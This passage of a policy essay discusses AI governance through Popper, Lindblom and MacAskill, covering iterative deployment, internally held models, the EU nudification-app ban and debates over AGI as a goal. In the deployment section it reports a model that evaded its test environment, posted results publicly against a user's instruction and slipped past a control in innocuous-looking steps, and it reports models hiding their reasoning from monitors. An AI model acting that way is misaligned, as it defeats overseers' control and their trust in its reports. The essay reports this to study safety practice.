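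This test favours mild policies. Suppose there is one chance in ten that AI soon becomes very dangerous. Reporting prevents 1 unit of harm in either case, while licensing prevents 100 units if AI becomes dangerous and causes 5 if it doesn't. Licensing is better on average, by 5.5 units to 1, but it still fails the test. Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to estimate the chance of danger. Their book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), says that estimating the probability of such a risk "is not meaningful" because nobody has past data to calibrate it. This is a fair objection to the number, but it doesn't settle what to do, since a government that decides against licensing is also acting on a guess about the danger.

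### Release, observe, patch, release again

OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in stages so that developers and society can find and fix problems between releases. The company says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, earlier systems could teach developers little about AGI, so it made sense to treat even GPT-2 with more caution than its abilities alone called for. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

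Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with criteria they set in advance. They release it, sometimes only to a limited group, and watch how people use and misuse it. When they find a problem, they change the model, its filters or the rules for using it, and add the failure to their tests. Then they release it again, more widely, or move on to a more capable model. OpenAI argues that this gradual pace also gives society time to adapt.

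OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such round inside the company. Staff had begun using a model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. One user told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it got past the restrictions and also posted them on a public website. In another case, it evaded a control through steps that each looked acceptable alone, so the evasion was visible only in the whole sequence.

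OpenAI's tests had not caught this behaviour beforehand, so the company paused access. Staff built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. They also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it until the user has checked it. Then they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

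This is close to what Popper wanted from an experiment. The step was small, people were watching for trouble, and they could stop. But they couldn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but others had already seen the technique in it and went on to use it in their own work, though in this case that harmed nobody. A more general weakness is that OpenAI chose the tests, graded the failures and decided when to resume. The outside critics Popper relied on could examine this round only after it was over.

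Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's 2025 statement and accused it of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that the statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does write there that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, so it doesn't propose just waiting for harm. Brundage's objection matters most when a test result is ambiguous and somebody has to decide whether doubt counts for or against release. Iterative deployment doesn't settle this, and a company with competitors has a reason to release.

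### When the strongest models stay inside the company

All of this assumes that companies release their models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some insiders thought companies should stop training new ones.

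A company that keeps a model to itself can watch its employees' use more closely than it could watch the public's, and it can cut off their access within minutes. But it will observe far fewer sessions. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million sessions. If two thousand employees each start five sessions a day, this will happen about once every hundred days. If the public starts a hundred million sessions a day, it will happen about a hundred times on the first day. Public release reveals rare failures much sooner, but it does so by exposing people to them.

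Society also can't adapt to a model it can't use. If internal models keep improving while public ones lag behind, any later release will be a bigger jump, but OpenAI argued for iterative deployment on the grounds that progress comes without big jumps. In 2025 the company wrote that it might one day limit a model to trusted users, or withhold the AI itself and release tools and technologies it had developed. Mills describes a similar idea, in which outsiders would get access through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers could then find faults in the products, but they would learn much less about the model behind them.

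Observation may become unreliable. Researchers have often monitored a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Mills's sources say that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give their monitors a misleading version. Developers can't fix a failure they don't know about, wherever the model is running. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face hack bears this out. Keeping models internal prevents most misuse by customers, but accidents can still happen, and almost no one outside the company could notice them.

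### How much evidence a rule needs

A government that wants to fix harms as they are observed has to decide what counts as an observed harm. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. He and several members of Congress objected that there was little or no empirical evidence for the dangers the bill targeted.

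The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, made a more careful case for tying rules to evidence in the journal *Science* in 2025. They argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. In a 2024 forerunner, which Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani's group wrote that before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The group also wanted research on marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. The reasoning resembles Lindblom's, since a strict rule against a danger that doesn't exist does harm and is hard to repeal once companies and regulators have organised themselves around it.

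Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they think the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can test whether a chatbot makes openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to detect. A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth launch, when it exploded.

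Scientists aren't necessarily neutral judges either. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a leading role for a major machine-learning conference, but Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers there in 2023. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco debate, in which a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence".

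Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules limit how developers do it, and often make them disclose things, as nutrition labels do. Poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule produces the missing information. Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for process rules, such as registering advanced models with the government, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen and the United Kingdom one.

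This removes much of the disagreement. Bommasani's group demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and it too wants governments to help produce evidence. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors didn't disclose ties to industry, which is a reason to read the article sceptically but doesn't show that it is wrong. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of registering a model practically negligible, which seems right. Independent risk assessments are more burdensome because they require scarce experts and access to company secrets, although the large developers had already promised to do some of this work.

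Neither group settles what to do about dangers for which good evidence may arrive only with the disaster. Casper and colleagues say that ignorance is not necessarily a decisive reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they don't say when a government should adopt one without good evidence.

### The ban on nudification apps

The evidence is easier to get when people are already suffering the harm. A Jotwell review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). The European Union has passed such a law against "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images.

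The EU's AI Act of 2024 banned several uses of AI, but not nudifier apps. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025 without including a ban. The Council, which represents the member governments, added one in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one. Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* reports that Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

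The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes such images as sexual violence and abuse, particularly against women, and warns of lasting psychological harm. The passages that justify the ban give no figures for how many people have been harmed. It was reasonable to act without them because there is little doubt about the harm or its cause. A woman who finds a fake naked picture of herself online knows that someone has wronged her and roughly how. Figures will matter more when legislators want to know whether the ban has worked. Campbell would have wanted a count from before the ban began, since complaints may rise at first simply because people now have somewhere to send them.

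The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended for making such material. It also may not sell a general-purpose system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless it has taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering requests and outputs. A business that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

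Legislators made the rule fairly easy to revise. Precautions count as adequate only if they keep up with the state of the art, so companies will have to do more as techniques improve, without a new vote. When people report that users have got round the safeguards, the company must correct the problem, which makes part of OpenAI's loop a legal duty. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The Commission must also keep reviewing the Act's list of banned practices, so it can propose changes if abusers move to tools the present wording doesn't cover.

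The same amendment postponed the AI Act's much broader duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices apply from August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objects that people will have to wait longer for important safeguards. Companies can also keep selling most systems already on the market by the new dates without meeting the duties, as long as they don't significantly change the design.

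Postponing the duties was itself a piecemeal correction, since legislators changed the timetable after finding that companies couldn't yet comply. There is no sign that the ban caused the delay. But the two decisions affect different victims. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved, or that it rejected many people like her. She can't easily report a harm she doesn't know about, so the postponed duties, which require companies to test their systems and keep records, matter more to her than to a victim who has seen the fake picture.

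### What the approach leaves out

A strategy of fixing harms as people observe them does not, by design, address:

- harms that nobody has observed yet, including errors that people would notice only when it was too late to undo them;
- diffuse changes that give no one in particular a harm to report, such as a gradual loss of human influence over decisions;
- choices between large goals, such as faster cures and more time for security, as MacAskill objects.

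## AI strategy that aims at a good intermediate state

In *Viatopia*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, William MacAskill rejects both utopianism and piecemeal engineering. He rejects utopianism because later generations have usually found its ideal societies appalling. He equates piecemeal engineering with the futurist Kevin Kelly's protopianism, the idea of gradual improvement without an ideal end state.

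MacAskill proposes aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a very good future, whatever that future is. The name means "by way of this place". He compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness. They could guess the way to their destination, deal with their most pressing problem, such as a shortage of supplies, or climb to higher ground and look around before deciding where to go.

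A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives an exact definition of viatopia. A society is a viatopia if its prospects are worth at least half as much as a guarantee of the "best feasible outcome". That outcome is a future so good that, judged from today, there is only a one in ten thousand chance of a better one.

Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and human extinction is worth 0. A society certain to reach a future worth 50 is then a viatopia, but so is one with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of extinction. Few people would describe the second society as on track. MacAskill gives another version for people who doubt that value can be measured on such a scale. It requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This version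 excludes the gamble and is closer to what "on track" normally means.

### The ranking argument

MacAskill argues that when many huge problems arrive together, people can rank them only if they have some view of where society should go. Protopians, as he describes them, refuse to act on any such view, and he fears they will take short-term gains at the expense of humanity's long-term flourishing.

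His test question is whether to speed up AI to gain cures and abundance, or slow it down to gain wisdom, security and coordination. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he explained how a protopian might go wrong. He said that about 100 million people die every year (the true figure is nearer 60 million) and that AI may let us prevent those deaths, so a protopian might want to develop it as quickly as possible.

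The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if AI might soon kill everyone, that is a near-term problem too. MacAskill answered that the risk is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism gives no way to say that one problem matters much more than another.

The second part of this answer is too strong. Popper's rule was to attack the greatest evil first, and when there are deaths on both sides, people can at least compare the numbers. Suppose faster AI would prevent half of the 60 million deaths a year. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on net, on average, if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.37 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but MacAskill's approach also requires that estimate, and the comparison doesn't depend on any view of the ideal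 society.

Popper's rule is less useful for comparing different kinds of evil, such as cancer and a dictatorship that might last for centuries. It gives no guidance about a future in which hardly anyone suffers but life is far less good than it could have been. Suppose humanity ends poverty and disease, then settles permanently into a comfortable existence with a hundredth of the value it could have achieved. MacAskill would count this as an enormous loss, though Popper would probably see no evil for a government to fight.

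The ranking argument therefore depends heavily on whether such disappointing futures are likely. MacAskill uses "easy eutopia" for the common-sense view that we need only remove the obvious evils and let technology develop. He told Wiblin that if this view is correct, viatopia "isn't that interesting", because we will probably reach it anyway. He rejects the view because he thinks a near-best future must also contain a great deal of whatever is best, which may be much better than things only slightly different from it.

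In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers designed them to fly. But engineers can see whether an aircraft flies, while people in a comfortable society might have no sign that they had missed something far better.

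### What a viatopia would contain

Rawls described primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which would help a society whatever future its people are aiming for. His examples are:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technology;
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition;
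- the ability to gain from trade;
- very little risk of catastrophe.

A society also needs to be able to steer. MacAskill wants it to keep many futures possible, and to help and motivate people to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win its debates over time, and its decision-making should give people as much as possible of what they value. All this must be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls both lists provisional.

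Wanting abundance and technology is a reason to speed up, while wanting low risk, coordination and reflection is a reason to slow down, so these goals together don't answer MacAskill's test question. He answers it from the definition of viatopia instead. He told Wiblin that avoiding a permanently bad future may be more important than getting the benefits quickly. A society that slows down can usually still get the benefits later, although people who die in the meantime will miss them.

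Even this answer depends on facts outside the concept itself. Slowing down may do harm if a less careful country takes the lead. In October 2026 Avi Parrack of Forethought argued that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because its real advantage over China in computing power for AI is about ninefold. If he is wrong, someone who wants a viatopia might have to favour speed.

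One reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out that protopians already work on most of the societal primary goods, and asked where the two approaches would lead to different actions. Besides the speed of AI, MacAskill's clearest example of a difference in the interview is the distribution of power. Some people who worry about catastrophe want very few actors, perhaps only one, to control superintelligence, because any developer might build a dangerous system. MacAskill disagrees because he thinks a single ruler would probably have mistaken values and no equals to challenge them.

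He would rather groups with different values shared power and made deals. People who care most about the Earth could look after it, while those who want as many happy lives as possible could settle distant stars, and both might get almost everything they wanted. His biggest worry about this plan is extortion. For example, someone could threaten to open the worst possible factory farm unless animal lovers paid them not to.

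### Whether the list is neutral

MacAskill presents viatopia as compatible with many visions of a good society, but some people would object to items on his list. A strict religious community may not want its members to reconsider their values, and MacAskill acknowledged in the interview that some believers would avoid reflection to protect their faith. Encouraging everyone to reflect therefore favors some of these visions over others. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar criticism of Rawls in 1973, arguing that primary goods such as wealth are more useful for some ways of life than for others.

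Later work at Forethought shows how much contested values matter and how much people can agree on without settling them. *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates how many people should hold power after superintelligence. In one of its models, "bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched. Everyone else is content with what happens nearby. The model defines the value of the future as the bodhisattvas' share of the distant resources.

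If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a group of 1,000 powerholders will probably contain no bodhisattva, so it achieves on average only about 9 per cent of the possible value. A group of 10,000 achieves about 43 per cent, and larger groups approach 50 per cent. After including other models, such as one in which a single person might destroy everything, the article puts the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. Its author warns that the figures are very sensitive to guesses, and thinks that considerations outside the models, such as fairness, favour sharing power more widely.

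Someone who wants to leave space untouched would reject the article's labels and call himself the bodhisattva. But he would get the same numbers, because the two groups are equally common in this example. He and the author could both oppose a coup by a handful of people while disagreeing completely about what should be done with space. This supports MacAskill's claim that people can sometimes identify a good intermediate state without agreeing on the final goal.

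### From ten thousand years to one month

Viatopia grew out of the "long reflection", an idea MacAskill developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. The long reflection is a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what the best society would be. Ord placed it between a first stage, in which humanity greatly reduces the risk of its own destruction, and a last one, in which it fulfils its potential (see the reference entry *Long reflection*). In 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He now treats the long reflection as only one possible viatopia, and thinks it might not have to last very long with the help of superintelligence.

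Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubted that humanity could remove the great risks before making other consequential decisions. The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar objection in 2021. To become safe, humanity would probably have to make large, irreversible choices about world government, settling space and enhancing human minds, which are the same choices people meant to leave for the reflection. This objection applies less to viatopia, which doesn't require people to postpone every big decision. But MacAskill's list still includes very low risk, and a society might have to give up some options to achieve it.

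In November 2026 Stefan Torges of Forethought questioned whether AI could shorten the reflection to months. He argued that AI could greatly speed up learning about facts, but that people also have to change what they value, which takes experience and practice. If an AI tells a man that a wiser version of himself would give up his desire for revenge, he still wants revenge. He could let the AI act for that wiser self, but he would then live in a world shaped by values he doesn't hold. Torges therefore sees the length of the reflection as a choice about how much to hand over to AI.

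Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), also by MacAskill, proposes a pause whose length isn't fixed beforehand. The country that leads in AI would pause development for one month. After each month its leaders, with better AI advice than anyone has today, would decide whether they need another. Once there is aligned human-level AI, the leading country could also invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates might agree only on temporary rules and meet again a year later.

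This is very close to Lindblom's serial policy-making. MacAskill notes that a similar process can entrench bad rulers. A world government that can keep itself in power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Short steps don't prevent this if the rulers alone decide whether to extend their power.

### Options and stability

MacAskill wants a viatopia both to keep many futures possible and to be hard to overturn. These aims can conflict, because a society that makes free debate hard to abolish has deliberately removed an option. Most people would accept that loss, but whether to give AI systems the vote is a harder case. Giving it to them might be irreversible, since they could vote against losing it, but refusing might let humans entrench their own control.

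In the interview, MacAskill praised the American constitutional convention of 1787 for choosing a method of government that left room for experiment and change. But the delegates also restricted later choices by barring any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, and any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Enslaved people had no vote at the convention. Anyone designing a viatopia has to decide which options to protect and who takes part in the decision, and the goal of preserving options isn't enough to decide either.

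A reader of Forethought's newsletter called the hope of a useful consensus an "intellectual utopianism". The one-month convention is open to this objection, since countries that can't agree on a constitution may also disagree on the rules for writing one. MacAskill's proposal for a pause depends less on consensus, because one leading country could start it alone.

### Whether markets would be enough

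MacAskill fears what markets and geopolitics will produce without a positive vision. A reader commented on his essay that markets might be the best route to a viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone defining it first. Under the reader's proposal, governments would prevent any one company from controlling superintelligence and would tax activities that harm others. He cited the theorems of welfare economics, which describe how markets perform without distortions such as monopoly or pollution.

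Another commenter objected that the first of these theorems guarantees only that nobody could become better off without making somebody else worse off. That can be true when one person owns everything and 8 billion live in misery, since giving them anything would leave the owner with less. Under the second theorem, markets can reach any such efficient outcome, including a fair one, if the government first redistributes wealth suitably, so a fair outcome may depend mostly on the redistribution.

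The first reader agreed that redistribution was essential, but thought that competition policy, taxes on harm and transfers might be enough, and were at least a better place to start than designing new institutions from scratch. Starting there is reasonable, since governments already have experience with all three. But they would still have to decide how much to redistribute and to whom, including whether AI systems should own property. Taxes on harm also work only while some government is strong enough to collect them from the owners of superintelligence.

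### What still divides MacAskill from Popper and Lindblom

MacAskill's description of piecemeal engineering makes Popper sound more hostile to ideals than he was. Popper allowed politicians to have a blueprint, as long as they put relieving present suffering first. His open society, in which people can criticize freely and remove their governments, already meets several of MacAskill's conditions for steering well. MacAskill's list can also do what Lindblom wanted ideals to do, which is make people notice a trade-off, in this case over the speed of AI, though it gives no method for making that trade-off.

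The three therefore disagree less about institutions than about how much anyone can know about the future and what people may sacrifice for it. Popper and MacAskill could both support slowing AI to prevent extinction or a lasting tyranny. They would disagree about a delay that let people die now only to make an already good distant future much better, because Popper refused to accept one generation's misery as a means to the happiness of later ones.

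Lindblom would have doubted that any official could use MacAskill's definition, which requires an estimate of the value of a society's entire future. He might have had fewer doubts about the one-month pause. At the end of the month, officials could check whether the companies had stopped and whether other countries had caught up, and then decide whether to pause again.

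## Whether building AGI is itself a utopian project

MacAskill wants to steer the arrival of superintelligence without committing anyone to an ideal society. Some critics think the companies building the technology have already made such a commitment, and that trying to create AGI is the kind of project Popper warned against. If so, a company could be engaged in utopian engineering even if it fixes its products' faults one by one.

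Popper never drew up a checklist, but his account of utopian engineering supplies six tests:

- scope: the project remakes society as a whole;
- end: its leaders have fixed an ideal state in advance;
- path: they have a plan for reaching it;
- power: the project puts great power into few hands;
- criticism: people find it harder to object and be heard;
- people: the leaders try to change people to fit the design.

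Popper argues that planners gather power, silence critics and remould citizens because they are committed to a fixed end. A project that transforms society without a fixed end may still be dangerous, but his argument about violence wouldn't explain why.

### What the developers have in mind

The companies developing AGI expect it to change society broadly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If such systems were cheap, few institutions that depend on paid work could stay as they are. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), compare AI with electrification and want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2024), describes an equally ambitious future in which everything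 goes right and AI makes 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* is a little more restrained. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, but he also expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant".

None of them describes a finished society. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it did not expect "an unqualified utopia", and Amodei calls his own details guesses and says most may turn out wrong. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) includes adaptability among OpenAI's five principles and mentions AGI only twice, compared with about a dozen times in the charter. But OpenAI still means to build AGI, and in 2023 it wrote that stopping AGI's development forever was neither possible nor desirable. The developers have largely settled on AGI as the means without specifying the society it should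 produce, which is the reverse of how Popper's utopian proceeds, starting with a fixed society and improvising the means.

Even this commitment has loosened. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A week later, Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman wanted governments to set such limits, although, as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found this hard to accept.

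A company's willingness to revise its plans isn't always reassuring, because it can also drop its promises. In 2023 OpenAI presented a cap on its shareholders' returns as a safeguard against reckless risks, and in 2025 it restructured and removed the cap. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that the principle of adaptability explicitly reserves the right to change course.

The developers have a fairly detailed plan for the technology but hardly any for society. Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. On how people will share in the wealth, Altman writes that governments may need "new economic models", but doesn't name one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei only begins to make what he calls a battle plan against the risks. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he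 admitted that safety advocates, including his own company, had mostly asked for laws that keep options open, such as export controls on chips, and that these weren't enough.

The evidence on power is more mixed. In its charter, OpenAI promises not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power". *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that Altman considers AI authoritarianism the greatest current danger. A month later, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said he feared both that people would lose control of AI and that a few companies or individuals would gain too much power by trying to prevent this.

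Some of the developers' own safety ideas would nevertheless concentrate power. OpenAI also promises in the charter to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. This would avoid a dangerous race but leave one fewer independent developer. In his 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI, then offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told his staff about three proposals the industry had discussed, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. He was only describing this idea, and Parekh (2026) notes in *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future, as Anthropic Goes Public* that he has elsewhere argued against a single superintelligence.

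AI companies can't jail their critics, but they can discourage criticism. Altman writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", yet until 2024 departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage the company. OpenAI ended the practice after journalists exposed it. Companies can also discourage criticism by presenting AGI as unavoidable. Altman writes that "the takeoff has started", and Amodei calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable".

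Popper would have recognised historicism in the belief that AGI is coming anyway. He held that even a long-lasting trend isn't a law, because it continues only as long as the conditions behind it do. Amodei is only partly a historicist, since he says that people's actions can greatly change the risks. But people who believe that AGI is coming anyway will argue about how to prepare for it and seldom about whether to build it.

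The developers don't set out to remake people. Altman and Pachocki say that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. Altman was less cautious in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post that called a merger of humans and machines probably the best outcome available.

Altman's more recent remarks bear on what happens when people don't fit the design. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he expected AI to shake up the software industry quickly. In the August interview that Huxiu summarises, he said he had underestimated people's inertia, and admitted that he still copies and pastes between documents himself instead of using his company's agent. Popper's planner would try to change such habits, but Altman mostly blames the products, which he thinks still lack a convincing design. The pressure to adapt may instead come from employers,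 who can require their staff to use AI.

### Gebru and Torres on inherited ideals

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think company documents leave out where the goal of building AGI came from. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they traced it to "TESCREAL", their acronym for seven overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, which favours enhancing people with technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

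Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out Gebru and Torres's argument. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the 1990s, genetic engineering raised the hope of improving people within a single generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists had developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres hold that the other TESCREAL movements descend from it or are close to it. In these movements they find the same discriminatory attitudes, the same preoccupation with IQ, and a shared belief that either paradise or doom is near. Billionaires who sympathise with the movements have given them tens of billions of dollars, and Gebru and Torres think this money has motivated much of the work on AGI.

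According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, believers first saw AGI as the most direct way to utopia, and some later began to fear that it would kill everyone. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council finds a similar pattern in stories about AI more generally, in which upheaval must come before a new Eden.

An idea's origins don't show that it is wrong, and a company may build AGI mainly because it expects to make money. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It covers both the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI and thinks doom very unlikely, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down advanced AI development. A label that fits both of them can't explain much about why anyone builds AGI. Gebru and Torres can reply that both men believe the stakes are cosmic. Their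 history of these ideas is useful mainly for judging whether AGI projects aim at a fixed end, since it suggests that some funders hold a more definite ideal than the companies' published plans contain.

Gebru and Torres's argument about testing doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge for the loads and weather it will face, but nobody can write such a list for a system meant to do any task. If a program has one job and fails once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail. If people use a system for 10,000 different jobs, testing each one as thoroughly would take 30 million trials, unless success at one job is good evidence of success at the others. Users also invent jobs that no tester thought of. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build well-defined systems for stated purposes.

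This is close to Popper's advice to avoid reforms too complex to learn from. But a general system can be tested for a specific use. A hospital, for example, can test how well a chatbot summarises patients' notes without testing its poetry. The argument is therefore weaker against careful buyers than against a developer who says its model is safe in general. It is strongest for misuse, because someone using a model to design a weapon won't submit that use for testing.

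### Whether AGI is a good goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that make it hard to choose good research goals, and they think talk of AGI worsens each one.

An "illusion of consensus" arises when people use one word for different aims. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. "Supercharging bad science" refers to vague goals that let researchers count almost any result as progress. For example, researchers have credited a model with "imagination" for linking objects to their visual surroundings, without showing that this resembles human imagination. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating the choice of what machines should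 be good at as purely technical, although intelligence, like health, is partly a judgement about what is desirable.

A "goal lottery" occurs when people adopt a goal because of luck or money, without enough other good reasons. For example, researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring attention and funding, even if they reveal little about how a model performs in ordinary use. Developers incur "generality debt" when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Finally, "normalized exclusion" keeps many people from shaping the goals. Those excluded include affected communities, experts from other fields and researchers who can't afford enormous computers.

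Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI research pursue specific and varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough, and answer that people often want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many different goals.

The traps are real, but some count less against AGI than others. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, a general-purpose model, and nobody can attribute that result to a benchmark that overstates a model's ability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also propose that, if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this goal could easily create its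 own illusion of consensus.

The remaining issue is who should define AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows how definitions of AGI contain choices about what matters. One proposed test requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, while another requires it to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A definition based on paid work leaves out a parent's care for a child. The people who write these definitions mostly have more power over AI than the people it may harm. Publishing the reasons for a definition wouldn't be enough, because most of the people affected couldn't use them to develop an alternative.

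Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest combining expertise with elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue. They don't ask for a referendum on every technical question. They follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose view of democracy Popper would probably have shared. She sees it as a way of solving problems by including everyone, trying things out and listening to dissent.

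Their argument shows that the developers chose AGI without asking voters. Voters might choose it too, so the argument doesn't show that AGI is a utopian goal. Altman writes that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, but his company had started building AGI long before any such process could have rejected it.

### The developers' defence

Developers can answer much of this from Popper's own writings. None of them has a blueprint for society, and competition among companies and countries would make one hard to impose. They deploy their products iteratively, and customers can refuse them. Many of their stated aims also address concrete evils. Popper's own examples of such evils included epidemics, and the OpenAI Foundation has initially committed $25 billion to curing diseases and helping society withstand the problems AI causes.

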